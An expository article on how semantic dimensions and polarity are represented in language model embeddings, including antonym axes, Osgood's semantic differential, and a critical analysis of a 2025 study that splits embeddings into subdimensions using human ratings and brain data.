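# How Semantic Dimensions Are Structured in Language Model Embeddings

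## Dimensions, subdimensions and the meanings of polarity

A language model represents a word or passage as an embedding, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. A single number in the vector rarely means anything to a human reader, but directions in the embedding space are more informative. The positions of many words along a well-chosen direction can correlate with how pleasant, strong or big people find the things those words name. A semantic dimension is a quality of meaning on which words differ by degree, together with the direction or subspace that tracks it.

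Researchers ask whether a semantic dimension has parts. Emotion, for instance, might contain finer qualities that vary separately, called subdimensions. They also ask whether dimensions are organised around opposites, such as good and bad or strong and weak, which is roughly what people mean by polarity. *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) claims that polarisation helps split dimensions into subdimensions. The significance of that claim depends on what polarity means, and the word has at least three meanings, which give different results when measured.

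### Vectors, directions and components

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input table holds one fixed vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token embedding. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that these embeddings are part of the model's weights, so a pattern among them is relevant to everything the model does, whatever the input. As text passes through the layers, the model computes new vectors, called hidden states, that reflect the context. For example, with invented numbers, the token embedding of *bank* might be (0.4, 0.5) in every sentence, while its hidden state at the eighth layer might be (0.9, 0.1) after *river* and (0.1, 0.8) after *savings*.

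Kozlowski and colleagues used token embeddings and had to drop 59 of their 360 words because those words did not correspond to single tokens. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used hidden states and kept all 360. They put each word into four short prompts (one asked the model to define it), averaged the hidden states over every token of each prompt, and then averaged the four results. Each vector therefore contains some information from the prompts as well as the word.

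The dot product measures how far a word lies along a direction by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. For a word at (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), it is 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Because that direction has length 1, the 3 is also the word's projection, its position along the direction. For a direction of any other length, the projection is the dot product divided by that length. Dot products grow with the length of the vectors (Singh, 2024, *Natural Language Processing*, course slides), so a word at (6, 8) scores 6 although it points the same way as (3, 4). Cosine similarity removes this difference by dividing the dot product by both lengths, which gives 3/5 and 6/10, or 0.6 for both words. It runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to −1 for opposite vectors. Both the raw projection and the cosine serve as measures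 of a word's position on an axis.

Principal components are computed from the data without anyone naming a quality in advance. The first is the direction along which the words spread out most, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Suppose four words lie at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each of the two original coordinates accounts for half of the variation. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 the words lie at 4.24, −4.24, 0 and 0, and along the other diagonal at 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. The squared positions sum to 36 along the first diagonal and 4 along the second, so the first component captures 90% of the variation and the second 10%. How impressive such a percentage is depends on how many variables were analysed. Kozlowski and Boutyline analysed 32 axes, and if those had all been perpendicular, each would have accounted for 1/32 of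 the variance, or 3.1%.

A principal component always has two ends, even when the quality it captures only runs from absent to present. The calculation normally begins by subtracting the mean, so words that lack the quality get negative scores. For example, four words that score 0, 0, 0 and 4 become −1, −1, −1 and 3. The top and bottom words then look like opposite poles, even if the bottom ones have nothing in common except that they lack the quality.

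### The antonym axis

The commonest way to get a direction for a chosen quality is to draw it between opposite words. Take N pairs of antonyms, subtract the vector of one member from the vector of the other in each pair, and average the differences:

axis = (1/N) × [(pos₁ − neg₁) + (pos₂ − neg₂) + … + (posₙ − negₙ)]

Kozlowski and Boutyline use ten word pairs per axis, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *terrible*. The two words in any pair also differ in ways unrelated to the axis, and averaging across pairs cancels some of those differences.

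In an invented example, *good* is (4, 1) and *bad* is (−2, 1), a difference of (6, 0), while *kind* is (1, 3) and *cruel* is (1, 1), a difference of (0, 2). Averaging the two differences gives the axis (3, 1), which leans towards the *good*–*bad* difference because that pair lies further apart. Kozlowski and colleagues avoid this by scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging, which here gives (0.5, 0.5), an axis midway between the two directions. The differences between real antonym pairs for one quality should vary less than these, but the two methods can still produce different axes.

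Subtraction also removes whatever the two opposites share. *Love* and *grief* are both strong feelings, so the difference between them leaves out that strength. The resulting dimension has two ends because the method builds it from a pair of opposites.

### Osgood's semantic differential

Psychologists were placing words between opposites long before language models existed. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) describes a method called the semantic differential, in which a person rates a concept, such as FATHER, on seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at the ends (happy–sad, hard–soft, slow–fast). The idea grew out of research on synesthesia, in which people see colours or shapes when they hear music. Ordinary students made similar matches in words, and 96% of one group paired *loud* with *large*.

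Osgood and colleagues treated each scale as a straight line through the origin of a space and each concept as a point in that space. The point's direction from the origin represented the quality of the meaning, and its distance represented the intensity. The antonym axis has nearly the same geometry, but it is built from a model's vectors instead of people's ratings.

To make scales for their first large study, the researchers read 40 nouns to about 200 students and collected the first adjective that came to mind for each. They made 50 scales from the most common answers and a few sensory pairs of their own. A hundred other students then rated 20 concepts, including BOULDER, SIN, BABY and TORNADO, on all 50 scales. The researchers correlated every scale with every other and applied factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that describes many correlated measurements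 using a few underlying quantities. Three of the factors made sense. Evaluation (good–bad, beautiful–ugly) accounted for 33.78% of the variation, Potency (strong–weak, large–small) for 7.62%, and Activity (fast–slow, active–passive) for 6.24%.

These three famous dimensions of meaning explained a little under half of the variation in this study, although later work often describes ratings as reducing to them. Some of the rest was noise, but Osgood and colleagues thought that some came from further factors that their scales were too few to reveal. Evaluation's lead was also partly due to the sampling, since nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were evaluative. The team therefore drew a new set of 76 scales from *Roget's Thesaurus*, thinning out near-synonyms. The same three factors were again the largest, though they explained much less of the total variation.

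Evaluation itself has some internal structure. An analysis of only the 34 most evaluative scales produced one general factor, on which every scale loaded, and several smaller ones. One of these grouped *successful* and *meaningful* with *cruel* and *dirty*. The example given is an infantryman saving his own life, an act that is successful but also cruel and dirty. This factor looks like a subdimension, and it is awkward for the method because it suggests that people can judge a thing good and bad at the same time.

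The rating form could not record that, because its instructions defined the middle position of each scale as both "neither X nor Y" and "equally X and Y". Osgood and colleagues assumed that opposites call up mutually antagonistic reactions, and they had some evidence. In an earlier experiment by Osgood, people who learned to link words of opposed meaning to the same stimulus responded more slowly and failed to respond more often than people given similar words. Still, because each scale runs between two opposites, such as *good* and *bad*, the form can only produce two-sided dimensions. The ratings show which scales go together, but not whether good and bad lie on one line.

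### Three things polarity can mean

Suppose each word has a score p for positive emotion and a score n for negative emotion, each zero or higher. Written as (p, n), *love* gets (3, 0), *grief* (0, 3), *table* (0, 0) and *bittersweet* (2, 2).

Polarity might mean a single axis, with positive words at one end, negative words at the other and neutral words near the middle. A word's position is then p − n, its positive score minus its negative score. This correctly gives *love* 3 and *grief* −3, but it also gives 0 to both *table*, which has no feeling in it, and *bittersweet*, which has strong conflicting feelings.

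It might instead mean two one-sided dimensions, one for positive emotion and one for negative emotion. Each runs from none to a lot, with no opposite at its low end, so all four words have different positions.

Or it might mean a dimension of intensity plus a sign, so that *love* and *grief* are equally intense and differ only in which way they point. If the sign is a bare plus or minus, this collapses back into the single two-sided axis, since intensity times sign is just a number on a line. To give *bittersweet* a place, the sign has to be a quantity in its own right, a balance that can be zero while the intensity is high. The natural candidates are p + n for intensity and p − n for balance. Dividing both by √2 keeps distances as they were:

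| Word | p | n | Intensity (p+n)/√2 | Balance (p−n)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *love* | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| *grief* | 0 | 3 | 2.12 | −2.12 |
| *table* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *bittersweet* | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

The two pairs of columns differ by a 45-degree rotation, which leaves the distances between words unchanged. *Love* and *grief* are 4.24 apart in either pair, and *table* and *bittersweet* are 2.83 apart. Two one-sided dimensions therefore describe the same plane as an intensity dimension with a graded sign, and evidence about which words lie near each other cannot decide between them. The single two-sided axis is a different hypothesis that captures less, because it keeps only the last column.

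An antonym axis also recovers that last column. *Love* minus *grief* is (3, −3), which points along p − n, and both *table* and *bittersweet* project onto it at zero. A match between this axis and human ratings is therefore not enough to show that emotion is one two-sided scale, because separate p and n dimensions can produce the same axis.

In the rotated plane, the words fill a wedge that is narrow at the neutral end and wide at the intense end, because p and n cannot fall below zero and so the balance can never be larger than the intensity. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) reports a similar shape in the fixed word embeddings of a small Czech sentiment-analysis model. The first principal component ran from negative words to positive ones. The other ran from words like *average* and *uninteresting* to words like *absolutely*, and strongly positive or negative words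 appeared only towards the intense end, which made the cloud triangular. Sentiment unsurprisingly dominated these embeddings, since the model was trained to judge it. *Absolutely* also sits about where *bittersweet* would, although it is an intensifier and does not express mixed feelings.

People's ratings show the same rotation. *Does it matter how you ask?* (Brielmann and Stolarova, 2015) reports a study in which 242 students rated 84 simple drawings. For half of the drawings, each student rated valence (how happy or unhappy the picture made them feel, on a two-sided scale) and arousal (how excited or calm). For the other half, they rated pleasantness and unpleasantness separately. Balance (pleasantness minus unpleasantness) correlated at .96 with valence, and intensity (the sum of the two) correlated at .75 with arousal. So the valence scale measures balance almost exactly, and intensity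 matches arousal fairly well but less closely.

The same data also support using a single two-sided axis, at least for harmless drawings. The pleasantness and unpleasantness ratings correlated at −.87. If the two had equal spread, about 93% of their joint variation would lie along p − n, leaving very little for intensity. The case for a second dimension rests on items like *bittersweet*, so emotion will appear one-dimensional in a word sample that contains few of them.

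Pierce, Harp and colleagues (2026), in *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli*, looked for such items. Their participants rated faces, scenes and words from 1 to 5 for positivity and, separately, from 1 to 5 for negativity. In the first of their two studies, clearly positive words had median ratings of 4.73 for positivity and 1.18 for negativity, clearly negative words 1.33 and 4.67, and ambiguous words such as *retreat* 2.63 and 3.09. These medians can't show whether people had mixed feelings about individual words, because they come from averages over many words, and a person who found half of the ambiguous words good and half bad would produce the same numbers. A better measure takes the lower of a person's two ratings for each item. Across faces, scenes and words, it averaged 1.97 for ambiguous items and about 1.5 for clear ones, where 1 means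 "not at all". This suggests that people do have mixed feelings about individual items, but fairly mild ones.

A two-sided scale loses all of this at its midpoint. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, a set of norms for 24,000 Dutch words, acknowledges that people would typically rate "bitter-sweet" concepts close to neutral. *The representation of emotion knowledge across development* adds that a midpoint rating can also mean that the rater is unsure and the answer depends on context. Its remedy is a grid with positivity on one axis and negativity on the other, which amounts to asking for p and n directly.

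The names of the axes can mislead as well. One well-known model of emotion has a "positive affect" dimension, which runs from excited to sluggish, and a "negative affect" dimension, which runs from distressed to relaxed. These are the valence and arousal axes turned by 45 degrees, and happy and sad are still opposite ends of a single line. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024) sampled 140 psychology articles and found that over half of those relying on the model showed signs of misreading the two terms as pleasure and displeasure. In the example above, p and n do mean pleasure and displeasure, not that model's dimensions.

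Current studies of language models inherit these choices through the ratings they use. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people rated words on ten dimensions. Nine of them, including time, space and socialness, ran from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Emotion ran from −6 to +6, and the researchers later rescaled it to 1–7 to match the others. If the rescaling was linear, a neutral word gets a 4 and a word with the most negative rating gets a 1, which on the other scales means the word is very low in the quality being rated.

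### When a direction counts as a subdimension

Finding a finer direction inside a semantic dimension is weak evidence of a meaningful subdimension, because a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes and any cloud of points has principal components. A candidate subdimension should also vary separately from the rest of its dimension, recur in other models and other samples of words, be recognisable to people, and have a separate effect on the model's behaviour when changed.

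Words that match on one quality but differ on another are useful evidence that the two qualities vary separately. Osgood and colleagues give the example of HERO and PACIFIST, which a rater may find equally good while calling one strong and the other weak. A correlation of zero between two directions is weaker evidence when the directions are principal components, because principal component analysis makes its components uncorrelated in the data used to find them.

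Osgood and colleagues warn that it is "no trick" to get the same factors again by choosing new scales that resemble the old ones. In their second study, they kept the scales but changed the people and the task. They dropped the concepts and asked, for example, whether *relaxed* or *tense* goes better with *sharp*. The correlation between the two sets of results was .97 for Evaluation, but only .68 for Activity and .45 for Potency, even though the team had rotated the new axes to fit the old ones as closely as possible. In other studies, where people judged political figures and policies, Potency and Activity merged into one factor that the team called dynamism, so a subdimension found for one kind of word can evidently be absent for another.

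Recognition is the least rigorous of the tests. The thesaurus study found a factor that combined masculine–feminine, heavy–light, healthy–sick and unusual–usual, and the researchers reported that they could not interpret it consistently. The opposite failure is probably more common, where a researcher looks at ten high-scoring words and too readily finds a name for them. A name would be more convincing if people who had seen only the name could predict which new words score high.

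The behavioural test uses steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal vectors and watching its output. If steering the model to describe a word as more pleasant always makes it describe the word as less unpleasant by the same amount, the model behaves as though it had one two-sided axis. If the unpleasantness can stay the same, there are two dimensions to steer. Steering cannot settle whether those two are p and n or intensity and balance, because one can steer along any direction in the plane. Separateness is also a matter of degree. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering a word's hidden states along one antonym axis also shifts the model's answers on other scales, by an amount that tracks the cosine between the axes. Steering along a candidate subdimension that is not quite perpendicular to its neighbours should therefore shift them slightly too.

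## Splitting embeddings with the help of human ratings

*Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, by Yunhao Zhang and five colleagues, bases its claim about polarity on six qualities of meaning that people had rated. The researchers identified a small part of the embedding space for each quality, searched it for finer qualities, and found 20 subdimensions, some of which looked like opposites. Together with the human ratings, their work suggests that embeddings represent emotion with more than one two-sided axis. The evidence that opposites organise the other dimensions is much weaker, because it rests on a few labels chosen by language models.

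### The ratings

The ratings come from *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 17,940 common Chinese words. Each word is rated on vision, action, social, emotion, time and space. The vision rating measures how easily a word brings an image to mind, and the action rating does the same for body movements. Each of the other ratings measures how closely the word's meaning relates to that dimension. *Football*, for example, scores 6.5 for vision, 5.4 for action and 1.3 for time, while *June* scores 2.3, 2.0 and 6.7. Each score is the average rating from 30 students in a pool of 80.

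These six dimensions are deliberately coarse. In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) collected ratings of 535 English words on 65 attributes that they thought were processed by distinguishable brain systems. The attributes for time include how long an event lasts and whether it happens at a predictable time. Zhang and colleagues object that some of the 65 attributes overlap heavily, with correlations above 0.8. They start from six broad ratings instead and try to recover the finer qualities from language models.

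Five of the six scales are one-sided, running from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). For emotion, the raters used a scale from −6 (very negative) to +6 (very positive). Wang and colleagues also provide an unsigned version, which takes the absolute value of a word's average rating and adds 1, so that words averaging −4 and +4 both get 5. Zhang and colleagues evidently used this version, since they describe a scale from 1 to 7 for how far a word relates to "positive or negative emotions", and the word *of* scores exactly 1 on it. A linear rescaling of the signed ratings would give a neutral word a 4.

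The raters therefore gave each word a sign, but it was removed before training began. Because the scores are averaged before the sign is removed, a word that half the raters score +4 and half score −4 averages 0 and counts as no more emotional than *of*. A word like *bittersweet* also counts as unemotional if raters place it near the midpoint. Still, the unsigned scores correlate at 0.617 with another team's ratings of how strongly English words relate to emotion, which suggests that they measure roughly the right thing.

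### How the method divides the space

The researchers used eight models. Two older ones, GloVe and Word2Vec, give each word one fixed vector. The other six, which include MacBERT-large, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, compute hidden states. The researchers fed these six up to 1,000 news sentences containing each word and averaged the word's hidden states at the final layer. They then used principal component analysis to shorten the vectors while keeping at least 80% of the variation, so later analysis could not detect a quality that lay mainly in the discarded variation.

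Zhang and colleagues extended a method that Liao, Lee and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explaining Word Embeddings via Disentangled Representation*. Liao and colleagues rearranged GloVe vectors so that some coordinates carried information about animals, others about locations, and so on. In the animal coordinates, the words nearest to *turkey* were *geese*, *flock* and *goose*. In the location coordinates, they were *Greece*, *Cyprus* and *Ankara*. The separation was incomplete. A classifier could tell whether a word was a location with 83.8% accuracy from the location coordinates, but also with about 70% accuracy from any of the other groups, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels used in that work with graded ratings, then looked for structure inside each group of coordinates.

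The rearrangement is close to a rotation. If V is the table of word vectors, with one row per word, the method multiplies it by a square matrix W to get new vectors X = VW. A penalty on the size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, keeps W close to a pure rotation (or a rotation with a reflection). For an exact rotation,

XXᵀ = VWWᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ

so every dot product between two words stays the same. The rotation adds no information and removes none. It only changes which coordinates carry which information. The aim is to find a rotation in which a few coordinates carry vision, a few others carry emotion, and so on. Each such group is a sub-embedding, and the remaining coordinates hold everything else.

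Five more training terms determine which rotation the method finds. One penalizes errors in predicting the ratings from the sub-embeddings. The penalty is quadratic for small errors but only linear for large ones, so a few badly predicted words cannot dominate it.

Another is a contrastive loss. For each quality, words rated above a threshold count as positive examples. The loss for word i is

−log [exp(xᵢ·xᵢ⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·xⱼ/τ)]

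where xᵢ⁺ is a positive example for word i, the sum runs over the words in the comparison, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes large dot products from small ones. The loss falls as word i becomes more similar to its positive example than to the rest. With unsigned emotion ratings, *love* and *grief* are both above the threshold, so this term draws them together.

The reconstruction loss measures how well a single-layer network can rebuild each word's original vector from its sub-embedding, but only for words that have the quality in question. This favours coordinates on which emotional words, for example, differ a lot from one another.

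To keep the sub-embeddings small, the method multiplies each coordinate by random noise during training. The noise has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), where p is a dropout rate learned for each coordinate and quality. A rate of 0.1 gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.33, which preserves most of the coordinate's information, while a rate of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 3, which obscures it. A sparsity penalty pushes the rates up, so a rate stays low only where the other terms in the loss depend on the coordinate's exact value. The sub-embedding consists of the coordinates with a rate below 0.4.

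Finally, an alignment loss discourages two qualities from sharing a coordinate. For each coordinate, let P₁ to P₆ be one minus the dropout rate for each of the six qualities. The method minimises

Σ log Pⱼ + (Σ Pⱼ − 1)²

If all six values are 1/6, this comes to −10.8. If one is 0.95 and the other five are each 0.01, it comes to −23.1. The loss is therefore lower when each coordinate belongs to one quality.

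### How well the six qualities separate

To test the result, the researchers trained linear regressions to predict the ratings from each sub-embedding and scored them on held-out words. With hidden states from LLaMA3-8B, the predictions correlated on average at 0.812 with the ratings that the sub-embedding was meant to capture and at 0.147 with the other five. The average correlation with the target ratings was slightly higher for Alpaca2-7B, at 0.827, and much lower for GloVe, at 0.544. Some correlation with the non-target ratings is expected because the human ratings also overlap, with vision correlating at 0.49 with action and at 0.40 with space.

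The researchers then removed one training term at a time for LLaMA3-8B:

| Training | Target correlation | Non-target correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.812 | 0.147 |
| No alignment loss | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| No sparsity penalty | 0.807 | 0.144 |
| No reconstruction loss | 0.804 | 0.147 |
| No contrastive loss | 0.804 | 0.148 |

Without the alignment loss, each sub-embedding predicts all six ratings about equally well, so the training creates the separation. The result still shows that a rotation can separate the six qualities with little loss of accuracy. This is unsurprising, since most of the ratings are only weakly correlated and the embedding space has many directions to represent them.

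The sparsity, reconstruction and contrastive terms hardly change the scores. The non-target correlation is slightly lower without the sparsity penalty, although Zhang and colleagues write that these terms further improve the separation. The rating-prediction term matters far more. Without it, only action and emotion had usable sub-embeddings, and these predicted their own ratings poorly.

These scores all concern the boundaries between the six dimensions, so they cannot show whether any one dimension has parts. The researchers did not report how removing a term changes the subdimensions. The emotion sub-embedding also misses some of what the model represents about emotion. Predictions from the full LLaMA3-8B vectors correlate with the emotion ratings at 0.849, explaining about 72% of their variance, while predictions from the sub-embedding correlate at 0.767, explaining about 59%.

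### The 20 subdimensions

Principal component analysis inside the six sub-embeddings gave 23 components. The researchers dropped three that correlated at less than 0.1 with the ratings for their dimension. Language models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then proposed names for the rest from their top-ranked words, and the researchers combined the proposals:

| Dimension | Subdimension | Some of its top words |
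|---|---|---|
| Vision | Static vision | *glasses, parrot, toaster, camellia* |
| Vision | Dynamic vision | *chisel, search, leap, knock* |
| Action | Outburst acts | *weep, shout, roar, laugh* |
| Action | Micro-movements | *blink, flicker, tremble, gasp* |
| Action | Forceful acts | *push-up, dive, karate, registration* |
| Action | Downward acts | *kneel, sink, order, play chess* |
| Action | Functional body acts | *applaud, run, ski, beg* |
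| Action | Bending/ritual acts | *bow, kowtow, squat, salute* |
| Social | Conflict | *duel, military, alliance, comrades* |
| Social | Collaboration & exchange | *pass, goal, vote, delivery* |
| Emotion | Emotional load | *obsession, love, hate, happiness* |
| Emotion | Negative valence | *death, disease, murder, grief* |
| Emotion | Positive valence | *love, romance, care, devotion* |
| Time | Temporal span | *tomorrow, millennium, era, ancient* |
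| Time | Historical change | *Northern Wei, Jin Dynasty, prefect, Friday* |
| Time | Commemorative events | *Christmas, birthday, holiday, winter* |
| Time | Dynastic eras | *Qing Dynasty, Yuan Dynasty, Song Dynasty, Ming Dynasty* |
| Space | Regional locations | *railway, suburban, southeast, capital* |
| Space | Sites & orientation | *north-facing, assembly hall, launch site, rural* |
| Space | Extreme spaces | *Arctic, cliff, canyon, outer space* |

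The threshold for keeping a component was low, because a component with a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variance in the ratings. All 23 components had statistically significant correlations, but with 17,940 words even a correlation of 0.015 is significant at the 5% level.

The number of subdimensions depends partly on the settings. Principal component analysis returns as many components as it receives coordinates, so vision has two subdimensions because two of its coordinates had dropout rates below the 40% threshold. Liao and colleagues let the user choose this threshold, and suggest 10% for a smaller, purer group of coordinates or 70% for a fuller but less separate one. Zhang and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody has to specify the number of subdimensions by hand, but the threshold and the sparsity penalty still affect that number.

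Comparing the dimensions is also risky. For each dimension, the researchers used the model that predicted its ratings best, which was LLaMA3-8B for vision but other models for other dimensions. The study found more subdimensions for action than for vision, but this may be because the models differ. It does not report whether the same components appear in the other seven models.

### Opposites on separate components

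The polarity claim is based on three pairs, which make up 6 of the 20 subdimensions: static and dynamic vision, conflict and collaboration, and negative and positive valence. The 13 subdimensions for action, time and space include no clear opposites. For instance, there is a component for downward acts but none for upward acts.

Even in the three pairs, the opposites are separate components, such as negative valence and positive valence, rather than two ends of one axis. The researchers note that the other end of a component typically holds words unrelated to its name, so the polarity they found consists of pairs of one-sided dimensions. Because principal components are always uncorrelated, whether two of them count as opposites depends entirely on their meanings, and therefore on their names.

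Several of the names are questionable. The top words for conflict include *alliance* and *comrades*. Those for collaboration and exchange include *pass*, *goal* and *assist*, which suggest football. The words for static vision name objects, animals and plants, while those for dynamic vision are mostly actions, so "nouns" and "verbs" would fit about as well. All eight words for positive valence concern love or attachment, and most of those for negative valence name some kind of harm. These two components could reasonably be called *attachment* and *harm*, which, unlike positive and negative valence, are not opposites.

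The lists may even make the names look better than they are, because the researchers picked eight of each component's top 20 words to reflect its meaning. Some odd words still remain. The "downward acts" component includes *issue*, *order* and *play chess*, which seem to have little in common with *kneel* and *sink*. In Chinese, however, common words for all three (下达, 下令 and 下棋) begin with 下, the character for "down". Words that share a character often share a token, which could make their hidden states more alike, so the component may partly track spelling.

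The database offers a better way to check the names. It includes Chinese translations of the 535 words that Binder and colleagues studied, and their raters scored pleasantness and unpleasantness separately. If a component captures positive valence, it should rise with the pleasantness ratings and predict them better than it predicts, say, how social a word is. Human ratings would be more convincing than names from language models, which may share the associations that the study is meant to measure.

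### What the emotion result supports

Emotion provides the strongest support for the researchers' view. Their training data did not distinguish strongly positive words from strongly negative ones, and the contrastive loss pulled them together. If some components still separate them, the difference must have come from the original embeddings. The reconstruction loss probably preserved it, since separating *love* from *grief* in a sub-embedding helps reconstruct their original vectors.

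The method also has no step that produces opposites regardless of what the words mean, as some decompositions do. *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space* (Hanselowski and Gurevych, 2019) splits two word vectors into a shared part, which points along their sum, and a remainder for each word. For the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the shared part is (3, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any two vectors of equal length give opposite remainders, even those for unrelated words such as *table* and *Tuesday*, but the paper takes opposite remainders to mean that the words' meanings are opposed.

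The rating database provides stronger evidence about emotion than the component names do. Wang and colleagues trained linear regressions on MacBERT's hidden states to predict the signed and unsigned emotion ratings. The predictions correlated at 0.894 with the signed ratings and at 0.861 with the unsigned ones. A single two-sided axis could not produce both results, because a linear function of position on the axis cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. Words at −4, 0 and 4 on such an axis would have unsigned ratings of 4, 0 and 4.

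The signed position alone does not seem to predict emotional strength well here, as it could if most emotional words in the vocabulary were positive. Wang and colleagues report that the highest correlations among all their ratings are 0.49 for vision with action and 0.40 for vision with space, so the signed and unsigned emotion scores should correlate at 0.40 or less. The hidden states must therefore contain at least one more direction that separates emotional words from neutral ones. This direction might represent something else that emotional words have in common rather than emotional intensity itself.

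This is evidence that a single two-sided axis is not a complete description. It does not show whether separate positive and negative dimensions are a better description than intensity and balance, because each pair is a rotation of the other. Zhang and colleagues found components that look positive and negative, but two features of their procedure make that result more likely.

One is the cut-off at 0.1, which can remove two-sided components. Suppose a component gives five words scores of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and their unsigned ratings are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is 0, so the procedure would discard the component. A one-sided component with scores of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 would correlate with the same ratings at 0.47 and be kept. If the analysis had split emotion into intensity and balance, the balance component would probably have been discarded. The cut-off removed no emotion components,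 so it does not explain this result, but it did remove one component each from action, social and time, and any of those could have been two-sided.

The other feature is the large number of neutral words. Suppose *joy* has a positive score of 4 and a negative score of 0, while *worry* has scores of 0 and 2. With only these two words, all the variation lies along the line between them, so the first principal component is a two-sided axis from *worry* to *joy*. If we add ten neutral words at (0, 0), the first component lies within 4 degrees of the positive dimension and the second within 4 degrees of the negative one. The analysis now gives two one-sided components, even though the scores of *joy* and *worry* are unchanged. Wang and colleagues report that only a small proportion of their words score high on any dimension, so their vocabulary resembles the second case. An analysis of emotional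 words alone might well find a two-sided axis in the same embeddings.

There are also three emotion components, but positive and negative emotion span only two dimensions, so at least one component must represent something else. This could be the difference between words for feelings, such as *obsession* and *disappointment*, and words for events that cause feelings, such as *murder* and *disease*.

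Plotting the positive-valence component's average score against the signed ratings of the 17,940 words would directly test whether the component is one-sided. If it is, the score should be flat from −6 to 0 and then rise from 0 to +6. If the component is a two-sided axis, the score should rise across the whole range. The plot would need no new data.

Human ratings give some independent support for treating positive and negative emotion separately. Binder and colleagues used evidence from neuroscience to decide case by case how to rate each pair of opposites. They kept pleasant and unpleasant separate because some studies suggest that each involves distinctive brain activity. For temperature, they asked about hot and cold but kept only the higher of the two ratings, so the result doesn't show whether something is hot or cold. They rated loudness but not quietness because brain imaging had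 found auditory areas whose activity rises with loudness and none where it rises with quiet.

A factor analysis of the ratings put *pleasant* and *unpleasant* on separate factors, rather than on a single factor with opposite signs. One factor grouped *disgusted*, *unpleasant*, *sad* and *angry*, and another grouped *happy* and *pleasant* with *arousal* and *attention*. This agrees with the split that Zhang and colleagues report, and it comes from people's judgments of English words. But the neutral-word problem applies here too. The 535 words include many tools, vegetables and pieces of furniture, which presumably score low on both pleasantness and unpleasantness and so weaken the negative correlation between the two ratings.

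### The brain test

Zhang and colleagues also tested their subdimensions against brain activity. Twelve native Chinese speakers had listened to 60 stories, about five hours of audio, during fMRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The researchers replaced each word in the stories with its sub-embedding and adjusted the timing for the delay in the blood response. They then used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the signal in each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue).

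The predictions were better than chance in many brain areas that other studies associate with language. The sub-embeddings predicted activity in more of the brain than the human ratings did for emotion and time, but the ratings did better for vision and action, which the researchers attribute to models learning only from text. If the researchers used the unsigned ratings here as well, the sub-embedding may have done better for emotion because it gave the regression three numbers per word, which could include the sign, while the ratings gave it one number without a sign. Adding the signed ratings to the comparison would show how much of the advantage remains.

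The accuracy of these predictions cannot show that emotion divides into these three subdimensions, because any other set of perpendicular axes in the same sub-embedding would fit the brain data equally well. Rotating the components does not change ridge regression's predictions if the penalty stays the same, because the weights can rotate with them. If X holds the components, w the weights and R a rotation, then (XR)(Rᵀw) = Xw, and Rᵀw has the same length as w. The researchers compared their results only with correlations between random vectors, so the test shows only that the sub-embeddings contain information related to brain activity.

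They also made maps by labelling each voxel with the subdimension that had the highest weight, and these maps do depend on the choice of axes. For example, a voxel with a weight of 3 for positive emotion and 2 for negative emotion is labelled "positive". If the axes are rotated to intensity and balance, the weights become 3.54 and 0.71, and the label changes to "intensity", although the predictions stay the same. Some subdimension will always have the highest weight, so every voxel gets a label whether or not the subdimensions are meaningful.

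In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) identify the same difficulty in studies that predict brain activity from dense embeddings. Different combinations of semantic directions can give identical predictions, so researchers cannot tell from the weights which combination the brain uses. Zeng and Gallant rewrite the embeddings in a larger space where each word activates only a few learned concepts. Their model predicted brain activity about as well as the dense embeddings did, and its weights were easier to interpret. Because the accuracy was about the same, though, their axes also need support from evidence other than the fit to the brain data.

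## Axes drawn between opposite words

Researchers can also find a semantic dimension by choosing a quality in advance, picking a few words for its two extremes and drawing an antonym axis between them. This doesn't require human ratings, so they can save those for testing the axis. The axes match the ratings often enough to show that embeddings contain information about size, danger, gender and many other qualities, but it is harder to tell whether embeddings arrange those qualities by opposites.

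### Semantic projection

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested the method on nine categories, including animals, cities, sports and first names, using GloVe's fixed word vectors. For size, they put *large*, *big* and *huge* at one end and *small*, *little* and *tiny* at the other, then averaged the vector differences between all nine pairs. Projecting *horse* onto the resulting axis estimates how big people think a horse is.

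The study paired each category with whichever of 17 features made sense for it, which gave 52 tests. Sports, for example, can be rated for danger but not for size. In each test, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The median correlation between their average ratings and the projections was 0.47. Correlations ranged from −0.15, for how expensive cities are, to 0.94, for the gender of first names. In the median test, the axis put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

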